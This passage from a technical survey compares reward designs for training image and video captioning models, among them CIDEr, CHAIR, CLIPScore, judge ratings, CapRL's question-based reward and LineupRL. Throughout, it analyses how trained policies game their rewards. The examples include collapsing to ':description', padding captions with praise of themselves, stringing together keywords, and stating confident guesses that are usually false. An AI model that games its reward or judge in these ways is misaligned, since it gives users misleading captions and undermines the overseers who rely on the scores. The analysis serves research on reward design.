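This formula doesn't use the image, so a false caption can score higher than a true one. Suppose a photograph shows a red bicycle leaning against the wall of a house, and the only reference caption is "a red bicycle leans against the wall". The table gives the scores of two captions, with all n-grams weighted equally to keep the arithmetic simple.

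| Caption | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a blue bicycle leans against the wall" (wrong colour) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| "a red bike is propped up by the house" (correct) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

The real weights would change these figures, but the false caption would still score higher unless "red" were far rarer in the dataset than the other words. More references help only partly, because CIDEr averages over them. If four annotators wrote the original reference and a fifth wrote exactly the second caption, the false caption would score 0.54 and the correct one 0.30.

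CIDEr works reasonably well for its original purpose. With 24 reference captions per image, it correctly predicted which of two captions people would find closer to the consensus 82% of the time, compared with 90% for human judges. But COCO, the dataset used for most of the later training, has only five captions per training image.

### Training on CIDEr

Researchers trained captioning models on this metric long before the term RLVR existed. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) sampled a caption from the model and compared its CIDEr score with that of the caption the model would produce in normal use. Training made the sampled caption more likely if it scored higher and less likely if it scored lower. GRPO makes a similar comparison but uses the average score of a group of sampled captions. The method raised the best CIDEr score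 on COCO's public evaluation server from 104.9 to 114.7.

Vedantam and colleagues noticed that repeating high-confidence words in a long sentence could raise its score on their metric. To make the metric harder to game, they proposed a variant, CIDEr-D, that penalises differences in length and gives no credit for repeating an n-gram more often than the reference does. When Rennie and colleagues trained a model to optimise CIDEr-D, trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a" still accounted for most of the gains. The researchers fixed this by counting the end of the sentence as a word, which made incomplete sentences score much lower.

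Training on one overlap metric can lower another. When Rennie and colleagues used METEOR, an older metric that also matches words, as the reward, the METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9 but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5. Training on CIDEr raised all four metrics they reported, which helps explain why it became the usual choice.

None of those metrics counts false statements. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure that does, called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

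$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

A program searches the caption for 80 types of object and their synonyms. It counts an object as hallucinated if the object appears in neither COCO's object annotations nor the human captions. Both sources are necessary because each includes objects that the other misses.

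One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a woman on the phone. A caption that also put her on a bench that wasn't there scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while a correct caption scored 0.54. One of the three objects in the first caption didn't exist, so its CHAIR_i was 0.33.

Rohrbach and colleagues then compared five models before and after self-critical training on CIDEr.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with a hallucinated object, before | After |
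|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for every model, but hallucination rose only for the three that were most accurate to begin with. It stayed the same for one model and fell for another. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise false objects enough, which fits the example of the bench. Part of the increase may also come from beam search, which was used for all the figures in the table and keeps the five most promising partial captions at each step. When the trained Att2In model kept only one, its hallucination rate was 10.8%, the same as before training.

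The false objects also tended to be likely from the wording alone. For nearly all the models, the most common was a dining table, often after words such as "sitting" or "on top of". Models that hallucinated more made errors that a language model would also make without the image. A reward for matching common wording does little to discourage such errors, because a likely guess often matches what annotators wrote.

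CHAIR would be a poor reward by itself. It ignores colours, counts and positions, so the caption with the blue bicycle gets a perfect score. A caption that mentions no objects at all does too. CHAIR is more useful as a separate check on a model trained with another reward.

### Similarity to the image

A score that uses the image avoids the need for reference captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors, *v* and *c*, and its training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The score is

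$$\mathrm{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

where the factor of 2.5 only stretches the results over a convenient range. The score agreed with expert ratings of captions better than CIDEr did (a rank correlation of 0.512 versus 0.439), although CIDEr had access to human references.

Hessel and colleagues also tested how well CLIPScore detects a false object. They paired correct COCO captions with versions in which one noun was changed, such as "bicycle" to "motorcycle", and counted how often each metric scored the correct version higher. CLIPScore did so in 87.2% of pairs, compared with 82.5% for CIDEr with one reference caption and 90.6% with four. The test didn't cover wrong colours or counts. Both captions in each pair also came from fluent human writing, while the captions from a policy in training may not be fluent.

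*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) shows the effect of optimising a policy for the score. It trained the same captioning model with different rewards and tested each version on COCO. The retrieval column gives the share of captions for which a search model ranked the right image first.

| Training reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human captions) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
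| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

With CLIPScore as the only reward, the model wrote more distinctive but ungrammatical captions. A description of planes at an airport ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP learned to match texts with images rather than to recognise well-formed sentences, so a string of relevant words can score highly.

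Retrieval nearly doubled, to well above the 29.5% for human captions. The search model was itself a version of CLIP, so this test probably shares many of the reward's errors and is weaker evidence of better content than it looks. A more independent test compared the captions with phrases that people had written about each image. The captions included 13.1% of the background words in those phrases with the CIDEr reward and 20.8% with CLIPScore. The longer, repetitive captions had more chances to include those words, but some of the extra detail must have been real.

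To repair the grammar, the researchers damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting or shuffling words, and trained an additional part of CLIP's text model to tell them from the originals. With *g* as its estimate that a caption is grammatical, the new reward was

$$R = 2\,\mathrm{CLIPScore} + g$$

This removed most of the repetition. In a comparison on 50 images, people preferred the resulting captions to those from CIDEr training by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest ties. The lead over the model trained only to imitate human captions was smaller, at 49.0% to 41.8%. That is about 1.7 standard errors, even if all 500 judgements were independent. The grammar term *g* is also a model's score, so a policy could learn to exploit it too.

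### A judge's rating

A vision-language model can process an image and its caption, so a designer can ask it to rate the caption. Xing and colleagues tried this as a comparison for CapRL. They prompted the model for an overall score from 1 to 5 based on how fully the caption covered the image, how much detail it gave about each object and how accurate it was.

A single rating for a whole caption hides which fault the judge found. A caption that omits a kitchen fire and one that invents a second person might both get 3. The rating also fixes a trade-off between coverage and correctness that should depend on the user. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over which of the two mattered more. On a coarse scale, a caption that is barely better than the rest may also get 5 while they all get 4, and GRPO then magnifies that small difference.

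Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO against two judges of about the same size. One was UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen-3b, a model built to score outputs, and the other was the policy's own starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They evaluated the captions with a text-only reader, a language model that answered benchmark questions from the captions without seeing the images. The table shows the reader's accuracy.

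| Benchmark | Before training | UnifiedReward as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 65.6 | 54.9 | 71.4 |
| ChartQAPro | 27.1 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| InfoVQA | 40.2 | 33.6 | 49.3 |
| WeMath | 54.4 | 58.2 | 54.3 |
| MMStar | 46.4 | 45.4 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 39.9 | 38.4 | 42.5 |

With UnifiedReward as the judge, captions got shorter until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions from text-to-image datasets that described only the main objects. The judge therefore tended to score short captions higher. GRPO cannot recover from this collapse because identical captions receive equal scores.

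The average of 38.4 almost certainly comes from a model saved before the collapse. A reader given only ":description" could hardly have answered 54.9% of ChartQA's questions correctly, since they mostly ask for values and labels from a chart. The paper also prints a paragraph-long caption from this run. So the small fall in the average from 39.9 to 38.4 greatly understates how badly the run ended. The rise on WeMath doesn't show that the captions improved either, because the reader can probably work out or guess many of the answers from the question.

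With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, captions instead grew long and included passages unrelated to the image. One caption of a survey chart ended with the claim that it was "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". It also said that younger groups had lower percentages than older ones, even though it gave 76% and 82% for the younger groups and 51% and 68% for the older. The policy had learned to add praise rather than correct this error, which anyone could spot without seeing the chart.

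Even so, the average rose by 2.6 points. About three quarters of the gain came from ChartQA, ChartQAPro and InfoVQA, where a longer caption can list more numbers and labels. The rating evidently rewarded some useful detail along with the padding. But this evaluation penalizes padding only lightly, because a reader can skip the self-praise and a false claim doesn't lower the score unless a question involves it. Training with CapRL's own reward, which closely resembles the evaluation, reached 48.3.

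### Whether a stronger judge would help

The runs by Xing and colleagues don't support their broad conclusion that judge ratings are fundamentally unreliable. Both judges were small and used nearly the same prompt, which asked for comprehensive coverage without discouraging length. The two runs failed in opposite directions, which suggests that the failures reflect the biases of the particular judges at least as much as the use of ratings itself.

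Ratings are also practical because they need no reference captions, boxes or stored answers, so a designer can use them on any image. Unlike CIDEr, a judge can accept "a red bike is propped up by the house" and reject the blue bicycle, if it reads the colour correctly. A larger judge should read images better and may be harder to fool with self-praise, as larger verifiers usually were in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

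A large judge can be practical to use during training. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to label responses to image-based queries as grounded, partially grounded or not grounded, worth +2, +0.5 and −2 before weighting. To keep training fast, they stored past verdicts and ran up to eight requests at once. Refusals skipped the judge and scored 0 for grounding, so on its own this term can encourage a policy to refuse rather than risk an ungrounded answer.

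*VCap* (2026), which proposes a different caption reward, argues that even a large judge gives noisy scores for completeness when it reads a long caption as a whole, and can't penalise a false claim about something it fails to see. A stronger judge would make fewer such mistakes, but training would still favour the false claims it misses. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a strong judge to check specific differences between captions instead of rating the whole text, at a higher cost. It warns that a policy may still learn to repeat safe details or hedge in ways the check doesn't catch.

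Length drift, the most visible failure in the CapRL runs, also occurs with rewards other than ratings. In CapRL++, a 2026 extension of the method, Xing and colleagues found that captions kept growing under the question-based reward without an added length term. *BalCapRL* (2026) instead reports that, without a length penalty, captions became shorter than the starting model's, possibly because a short caption has fewer chances to be wrong. An upper limit on length didn't prevent this, but adding a lower limit did. Similar limits might have stopped the collapse to ":description", but a policy could still fill the permitted length with praise for its own caption.

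## Scoring a caption by the questions it lets a reader answer

CapRL scores a caption by how useful it is, whereas a judge's rating is an overall impression. A language model that sees the caption but not the image answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and the reward is the share it gets right. The more of the image's facts a caption contains, the more questions the model can answer. Marking is as simple as in visual question answering, since a program compares the chosen option with the correct one.

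### How CapRL computes the reward

Before training, the large vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes the questions, and the no-image filter removes the guessable ones. During training, the policy receives an image and a request to describe it, but never the questions, and samples a group of captions.

For each caption, a program draws one of the image's questions at random, shuffles the answer options, and passes the caption and the question to the reader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It does this *N* times and averages the results:

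$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[L\big(c,\ \mathrm{shuffle}(q_k)\big) = a_k\right]$$

Here *c* is the caption, *L* is the reader, *q*_k is the question in draw *k*, and *a*_k is its right answer. The bracket is 1 if the reader picks the right answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the captions in the group as usual. Xing and colleagues add no reward for format, because a caption can have any layout that the reader can follow.

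Suppose a photograph shows five bicycles by a brick wall, and the nearest one is red. The photograph has three questions, each with four options, about the number of bicycles, the colour of the nearest one and the material of the wall. The reader can answer the question about the wall from the caption "Some bicycles stand by a brick wall", and it has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The expected reward is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3, or 0.5. The caption "Five bicycles, the nearest one red, stand by a brick wall" gets a reward of 1.

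### How many questions and attempts are enough

A single attempt measures a caption poorly because the reader favours some option positions over others and one answer can only produce a reward of 0 or 1. If the reader has an even chance of being right on each independent attempt, the reward averaged over *N* attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.25/*N*), which is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.25 for four and 0.18 for eight. When Xing and colleagues varied *N*, the trained models averaged 47.3 over five benchmarks with one attempt, 47.6 with two, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight. Four attempts therefore seem to be enough, and each further attempt requires another call to the reader for every caption.

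The number of questions per image matters even less. Training on 20,000 images with one question each raised the average on the same five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and using two or three questions per image raised it to 48.5. More than half of the single-question gain came from InfoVQA, which tests the reading of infographics, where the score rose from 40.2 to 59.8.

One question can cover only a small part of an image, but the policy doesn't know which question will follow, so it probably does best by describing everything that questions tend to cover. Even with one question per image, the questions across 20,000 images cover many kinds of detail. What the policy learns also carries over between kinds of image. Training only on documents and charts improved captions of natural images, and vice versa.

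### Results with and without a reader

The main evaluation is Prism, which was also used to test the judge-trained models. Training on the full CapRL dataset raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average over 11 benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has 24 times as many parameters, also scored 48.3. About two thirds of the gain came from the four chart and infographic benchmarks.

Prism scores captions the same way the reward does, and its reader is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The small model was trained to write for nearly the same reader, while the 72B model was not. The tie shows that this reader answers questions roughly as well from either model's captions, but not that the small model can read images as well as the large one.

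Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, ran their own Prism evaluation of the trained model, CapRL-3B. Five datasets appear in both evaluations.

| Dataset | Xing and colleagues, before and after training | Gain | Tang and colleagues, before and after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA | 40.2 → 64.8 | 24.6 | 51.8 → 55.9 | 4.1 |
| ChartQA | 65.6 → 80.5 | 14.9 | 69.7 → 73.9 | 4.2 |
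| CharXiv | 21.8 → 32.4 | 10.6 | 31.7 → 35.1 | 3.5 |
| MathVerse | 32.8 → 36.4 | 3.6 | 29.5 → 33.2 | 3.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | 28.6 → 30.7 | 2.1 | 37.0 → 41.0 | 4.0 |

The average gain on these datasets, calculated from the published scores, is 11.2 points in the first evaluation and 3.9 in the second. The teams may have used different readers, prompts or samples of questions, any of which could explain the gap. CapRL-3B beats its starting model on every dataset in both evaluations, but the size of the improvement evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

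Tang and colleagues also compared captions directly. In CapArena, a benchmark of 600 pairwise comparisons, a judge model rates a candidate's caption as better than, worse than or as good as another model's. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, the average score against three rival models was −6.9 for the starting model and 17.6 for CapRL-3B. This test uses no questions, but a judge that prefers detailed or long captions could favour the same captions as question-based scoring.

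The more independent test uses no reader. Xing and colleagues used captions to pretrain new vision-language models, which then answered questions with the image as input. Each new model combined a pretrained language model with a pretrained image encoder and went through three stages: alignment on 558,000 captions, further training on about a million captions, and fine-tuning on instructions. Only the second-stage captions differed between models.

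CapRL-3B wrote new captions for two widely used datasets, ShareGPT4V-1M and DenseFusion-1M, so that the images stayed the same. The table gives the new models' averages over 12 benchmarks. A model that skipped the second stage averaged 55.5.

| Images | Original captions | CapRL-3B's captions |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V-1M | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| DenseFusion-1M | 57.1 | 59.9 |

The new captions gave better results on both sets of images. InfoVQA again improved a lot, from 46.1 to 52.1 and from 49.4 to 55.0, this time with no text-only reader that the captions might be tailored to. CapRL-3B's captions therefore contain information that another model can learn from, and are better training data than two established datasets. But the baselines don't include captions of the same images by Qwen2.5-VL-3B before its CapRL training, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from the reward and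 how much the captioner already had.

### When a guess raises the reward

The reward formula has two consequences for accuracy. The calculations below apply it to invented cases and assume that the reader believes the caption.

A false detail doesn't lower the reward if no question is about it. Suppose the second bicycle caption adds "while a man in a blue coat watches", but there is no man. None of the three questions is about people, so the reader gives the same answers, the reward is still 1, and both versions get the same advantage. But changing "five" to "six" lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.67, because the reader fails the question about the number. If a caption makes 30 claims and each of the three questions tests a different one, the other 27 could be false without changing the reward.

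Over many images, the policy cannot predict which details it can invent without losing reward. Its incentive to be accurate about a kind of detail depends on how often questions cover that kind. Questions about charts are often about values and labels, so errors in these lower the reward considerably on average. If no questions cover the mood of a scene, inventing one does not lower the reward.

The other consequence concerns details that questions do cover. When the caption omits such a detail, the reader has to guess, and it is right with some probability *g*, which is 0.25 for four equally plausible options. When the caption states the detail and the policy is right with probability *p*, the reader is right with probability *p*. The expected change from stating it is therefore

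$$u\,(p - g)$$

where *u* is the probability that a question drawn for the caption concerns the detail. Stating it raises the expected reward whenever *p* is greater than *g*, however rarely the question comes up. The table assumes that the question does come up and that every wrong count is one of the wrong options.

| Policy's confidence in the count | Expected score if the caption states it | Expected score if it doesn't | Stated counts that are false |
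|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 90% |

In the second row, the policy does better by giving a count, even though the count is usually false. Leaving the count out would score 0.25, so a correct guess gains 0.75 and a wrong one loses only 0.25.

The true break-even point can be lower than 0.25. If half of the wrong counts match none of the options, the reader has to guess in those cases, just as with no count. Stating the count then improves the expected score once confidence exceeds about 0.14. The break-even point is higher than 0.25 if the reader can guess well from common knowledge, because leaving out the count then gives a higher expected score.

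A caption that expresses uncertainty also earns less than a confident guess. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.40 to five bicycles and 0.35 to four. If it writes "four or five bicycles", the reader has to guess between the two, so the expected reward is (0.40 + 0.35)/2, or 0.375. Writing "five bicycles" has an expected reward of 0.40, but the range is more truthful and probably more useful to the caption's user.

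GRPO changes these thresholds somewhat, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose half of a large group states the count, the other half omits it, and the captions are otherwise equivalent. The captions that state the count score 0.75 higher on average if it is right and 0.25 lower if it is wrong. The smaller gap comes with a smaller standard deviation, so the division enlarges it more. With four attempts by the reader, all on this question, the break-even confidence rises from 0.25 to about 0.41. With unlimited attempts it would reach 0.5. Other differences between the captions add variance in both cases, which moves the break-even confidence back towards 0.25. While it is below 0.5, training can still favour a statement that is false more often than true.

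A designer could raise the threshold by adding the option "the caption doesn't say", with a score of 0, and giving wrong answers a score of −*k*. Stating a detail then raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.8 for a penalty of 4. This works only if the reader chooses the new option when it should, and a small model may guess instead. The change also doesn't solve the problem with the man in the blue coat.

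### Length and format terms in CapRL++

A policy that doesn't know the questions can also raise its chances by writing more. CapRL++, the June 2026 extension of the method to video, therefore adds two terms to the reader's accuracy:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{acc}} + \alpha R_{\mathrm{format}} + \beta R_{\mathrm{len}}$$

where α and β are weights. The length term *R*_len is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, falls in a straight line to 0 at 3,072 tokens, and stays at 0 beyond that. Without it, more than 30% of the captions in training ran so long that the system cut them off. With it, Xing and colleagues found that lengths settled into a stable range and benchmark scores stayed about the same. The extra text had evidently contributed little.

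The limit of 2,048 tokens is generous, at well over a thousand English words. Every caption below it receives the same bonus, which cancels out within the group. The term therefore stops captions from growing indefinitely but does not reward the model for dropping a doubtful sentence from a 500-word caption.

The format term applies to video, where captions should say when events happen. A program finds the timestamps in a caption and computes

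$$R_{\mathrm{format}} = 0.5\,v + 0.5\,o$$

where *v* is the share of timestamps that are valid, for example with an end no earlier than the start, and *o* is 1 if the start times are in order and 0 if not. A caption with one well-formed timestamp gets full marks even if the event happened at another time. The accuracy of the times depends on the questions, some of which ask at what moment something occurs.

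CapRL++ also uses questions from more than one model, including Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini-3-Flash, to reduce the bias of any single model. Another video method, *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026), combines questions about six aspects of a clip with a length penalty and a check for false objects, actions and event order.

### Whether trained captioners hallucinate more

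The incentives suggest that question-based training would add false details to captions along with true ones. Tang and colleagues tested this by splitting captions into atomic statements and having a vision-language model check each one against the image. Their correctness score, which is higher when fewer statements are hallucinated, averaged 67.77 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 66.91 for CapRL-3B across nine datasets.

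The fall is only 0.86 points, or 1.27% of the original score. Tang and colleagues call it a significant increase in hallucination but report no error bars. The score fell on seven datasets, most of all on MME, a general test of perception (from 65.81 to 62.65). It rose on two, including ChartQA (from 61.73 to 63.86). That pattern would make sense if CapRL's questions check charts more thoroughly than ordinary scenes, though the experiment didn't test this.

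The checking model probably makes many mistakes. On AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, all seven captioners in the comparison, including Qwen3-VL-32B, scored between 48.6 and 52.4. A model like Qwen3-VL-32B is unlikely to be wrong in about half of what it writes about school diagrams. An average difference of less than one point could come from checking errors.

Xing and colleagues found that factuality rose slightly rather than fell in their own test of CapRL++. On HAT, a captioning benchmark, the same starting model's factuality score rose from 79.3 to 80.5 and its coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7. Together, the two results show a large gain in coverage and little change in the share of statements that are true.

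Even if the share of correct statements stays stable, a longer caption can contain more false ones. If training doubled the number of statements in a caption from 20 to 40, the number of false statements would rise from about 6.4 to 13.2 at the correctness scores that Tang and colleagues measured. Someone who needs a complete record may accept that, but a reader who acts on every sentence would have about twice as many chances to be misled.

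The trade-off is clearer in video. The table compares Qwen3-VL-4B before and after CapRL++ training. Recall measures how much of a detailed reference description the caption covers, and precision measures how much of the caption agrees with the reference.

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
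| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Precision fell by 7 to 11 points. Xing and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors and occasional hallucinations in longer captions, and partly to true details that the references don't contain. The figures don't measure how much each cause contributed.

The amount of training may also matter. Tang and colleagues report that when the reward depended only on answering questions, correctness dropped markedly late in training while the reward kept rising. When they trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with this reward alone, its correctness rose from 64.53 to 65.84 on ChartQA but fell from 82.32 to 81.93 on OCRBench, a test of text reading. To address this, they add a second reward that checks the caption's own statements.

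### Picking the described item out of a line-up

A question-based reward depends on good questions, which are hard to write for some material. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *LineupRL*, where they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe line charts of time series, such as river flow or electricity demand. For comparison, they trained one version with a reward modelled on CapRL, using questions that a vision-language model wrote from the charts. Only 28% of the roughly 95,000 questions passed a check against the underlying numbers, and 99.4% of those offered four time intervals as the options.

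The reader's accuracy on validation charts rose from 28.7% to 61.9% with this reward, but the captions became less useful for telling one series from another. When other language models had to find the described series among four, their accuracy fell from 55.0% to 44.8% on one benchmark and from 75.1% to 59.9% on another. One caption mentioned 21 positions in time but no values. The instructions to the question writer had ruled out exact values because the charts didn't label individual points, so a caption gained nothing by estimating them.

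LineupRL replaces the questions with a choice. The reader, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gets the caption and *K* series printed as raw numbers, and has to pick the one that the caption describes. The other series are the distractors. The reward is

$$r(c,x) = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[L\big(c,\ \mathrm{list}_i(x)\big) = i\right]$$

where list_i(*x*) puts the true series *x* in position *i*. With *K* = 4, the reader makes four choices, one for each position, so a preference for a particular position cancels out. Nobody has to write questions or reference captions. The reader also works from the data itself, so the misreadings of a second vision-language model don't enter the reward.

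This training raised the accuracy of the other readers to 70.9% and 88.6% on the two benchmarks. That test resembles the reward, but the captions also did better on two other kinds of test. The share of reference captions that the new captions implied rose from 29.6% to 40.0% on the first benchmark and from 35.2% to 61.1% on the second. A separate model that used only the captions to forecast or reconstruct the series also had lower errors with the new captions than with the starting model's captions on all eight tests.

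### What the choice of distractors decides

A caption earns this reward when it lets the reader tell the true series from the distractors, so the distractors determine which details are worth stating. Zhang and colleagues first considered making distractors by shuffling, reversing or rearranging the true series. The reader could then pick out the true series 72.5% of the time without a caption, presumably because the altered series looked artificial. The captioning model can learn little from a reward based on such distractors, as with guessable questions.

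They therefore used other real series of the same length. For each training series, they found the eight closest in mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, excluding any that shared too long a stretch with it, and drew three of the eight at each step. With these close series and no caption, two test readers were right 18% to 29% of the time, near the 25% expected by chance.

To see how much closeness mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained another version with random series of the same length. They reported training accuracy on a scale that subtracts chance, and the table shows it converted back to ordinary accuracy.

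| Result | Closest series as distractors | Random series as distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's accuracy on the training task | 90.4% | 98.7% |
| Reference captions that the new captions imply | 50.6% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy of other readers in finding the series | 79.7% | 70.4% |
| Forecasting error, relative to the first column | 1.00 | 1.21 |

Random distractors gave higher rewards but worse captions. A random series usually differs from the true one in level or range, so a caption can identify the true series by roughly stating its level. When the candidates have the same level and range, the caption has to describe the shape.

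Harder choices don't always help, though. With eight candidates instead of four, the captions implied fewer of the reference statements, and forecasting error rose by 11%. On captions that no trained model had written, the reader was less accurate with more candidates, which made the reward noisier. Smaller readers caused the same problem. Readers with 3 and 7 billion parameters were close to chance on two benchmarks, and models trained against them wrote captions that implied no more of the reference statements than the starting model's did. Each of these settings was trained only once.

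The same choice would arise with photographs. The next table is an invented illustration for the photograph of five bicycles.

| The three distractors | What the caption has to mention | Likely effect of writing "four bicycles" |
|---|---|---|
| A kitchen, a beach and a cat | Bicycles | None, since only one photograph has bicycles |
| Five bicycles in three other places | The brick wall | Little, since the count is wrong for every photograph |
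| Three, four and six bicycles by the same wall | The number of bicycles | The reader picks the wrong photograph |

Only the last set of distractors penalises the false count. Even with that set, the policy may gain by guessing. If the rest of the caption has narrowed the choice to the photographs with four and five bicycles, omitting the number gives an average reward of 0.5, so stating it raises the expected reward when the policy's confidence is above 0.5. If all four photographs are still possible, the threshold is 0.25 again. As with questions, a false detail that doesn't affect the choice isn't penalised, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee that every statement in a caption is correct.

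The method would also lose an advantage on photographs, because a language model can read a time series as a list of numbers but can't read a photograph that way. The reader would have to be a vision-language model, which might misread the candidates, or a language model working from annotations, which leave things out. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on image captioning trained retrieval models for this role, with distractors drawn at random or by image similarity. Similar images are better distractors only if the reader can see how they differ. If it can't tell four bicycles from five, the reward for a correct count will be mostly noise.

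## Scoring a caption claim by claim

Unlike a question-based reward, a claim-based reward scores the caption's own statements, so mentioning a man in a blue coat who isn't in the image can lower the reward even if nobody wrote a question about him.

### Claims, precision and recall

The scorer splits the caption into claims, checks each one against the image, looks for important facts that are missing, and combines the counts. For example, the photograph of five bicycles by a brick wall, the nearest one red, might get the caption "Five bicycles, the nearest one blue, stand by a brick wall while a man in a blue coat watches." A parser or a language model might split this into six claims: there are bicycles, there are five of them, the nearest is blue, there is a wall, the wall is brick, and a man in a blue coat is watching. The nearest bicycle is red and the photograph shows no man, so the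 caption has two hallucinations.

Finding omissions requires a second list, of facts that a good caption of this photograph should contain. Suppose it has eight entries: the bicycles, their number, the red one, the wall, its material, a basket, a puddle and a parking sign. The caption omits four of them. The wrong colour counts as both a false claim and an omission, because the caption mentions a blue bicycle that isn't there and leaves out the red one.

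Tang and colleagues define both sides of this count. If *B*_x is the set of basic facts in the image and *B*_y is the set of facts stated in the caption, then

$$\mathrm{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}, \qquad \mathrm{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}$$

Completeness is recall, and correctness is precision. In the example, recall is 4/8, or 0.50, and precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The caption "There are bicycles" has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/8, so a reward needs to measure both.

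Tang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe either set directly. The score also depends on how a program splits the text into claims. If it counts the man, his coat and the coat's colour as three claims, precision falls to 4/8 although the caption is the same. Existing methods differ mainly in where they get the two lists and whether they compare the claims with the image.

### Objects, attributes and relations

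*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for correcting its own caption. The model writes a caption, is told to improve it, and writes a second version. A scene-graph parser, which extracts a sentence's contents as a structured list, then turns both versions and a reference caption into sets of objects, attributes (such as colours) and relations (such as "on top of"). Subtracting each version's sets from the other's shows what the model added and removed.

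For each added or removed object *o*, a program finds the most similar object in the reference caption. The similarity *s*(*o*) is the cosine between the vectors that a text model assigns to the two phrases. The reward includes the sums

$$\sum_{o\ \mathrm{added}} \big(s(o)-\tau_a\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{o\ \mathrm{removed}} \big(\tau_r-s(o)\big)$$

where τ_a and τ_r are thresholds. Adding an object that the reference mentions raises the reward, and so does removing one that it doesn't mention. The reward also includes a count of clearly correct changes and a separate punishment for adding unsupported details or deleting correct ones. Relations carry no punishment because they are harder to match. Training uses a simple policy gradient without a group comparison: a positive reward makes the corrected caption more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

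An experiment with Qwen2-VL-7B shows why the penalty is necessary. The table gives the results for objects in 500 images, after the model corrected its captions.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference captions only | 80.46 | 62.19 | 69.32 |
| Reward without the punishment | 77.52 | 67.56 | 71.54 |
| Full reward | 80.20 | 66.00 | 71.63 |

Without the penalty, the model mentioned more of the right objects but also more wrong ones. Adding the penalty restored almost all of the lost precision and lowered recall by about 1.6 points. F1 was nearly the same in both cases, so F1 alone would not have shown the difference.

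The reward depends on the reference caption being complete. Human experts corrected GPT-4o's captions for the 6,500 training images and were told to include at least 80% of the objects in each image. The policy can therefore lose reward for correctly mentioning an object that the reference omits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but observed that it was less common with fairly complete references and did little harm. For evaluation, but not for the training reward, they had GPT-4o list further objects and people check them, so that gaps in the reference would not lower precision.

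The parser's three categories also leave things out. *ClaimDiff-RL* argues that a fixed scheme of objects, attributes and relations may miss lettering, lighting, style, repetition and ambiguity. Comparing word vectors can let errors through, since "bus" and "truck" may have similar vectors even when only one is in the photograph.

### Separate rewards for completeness and correctness

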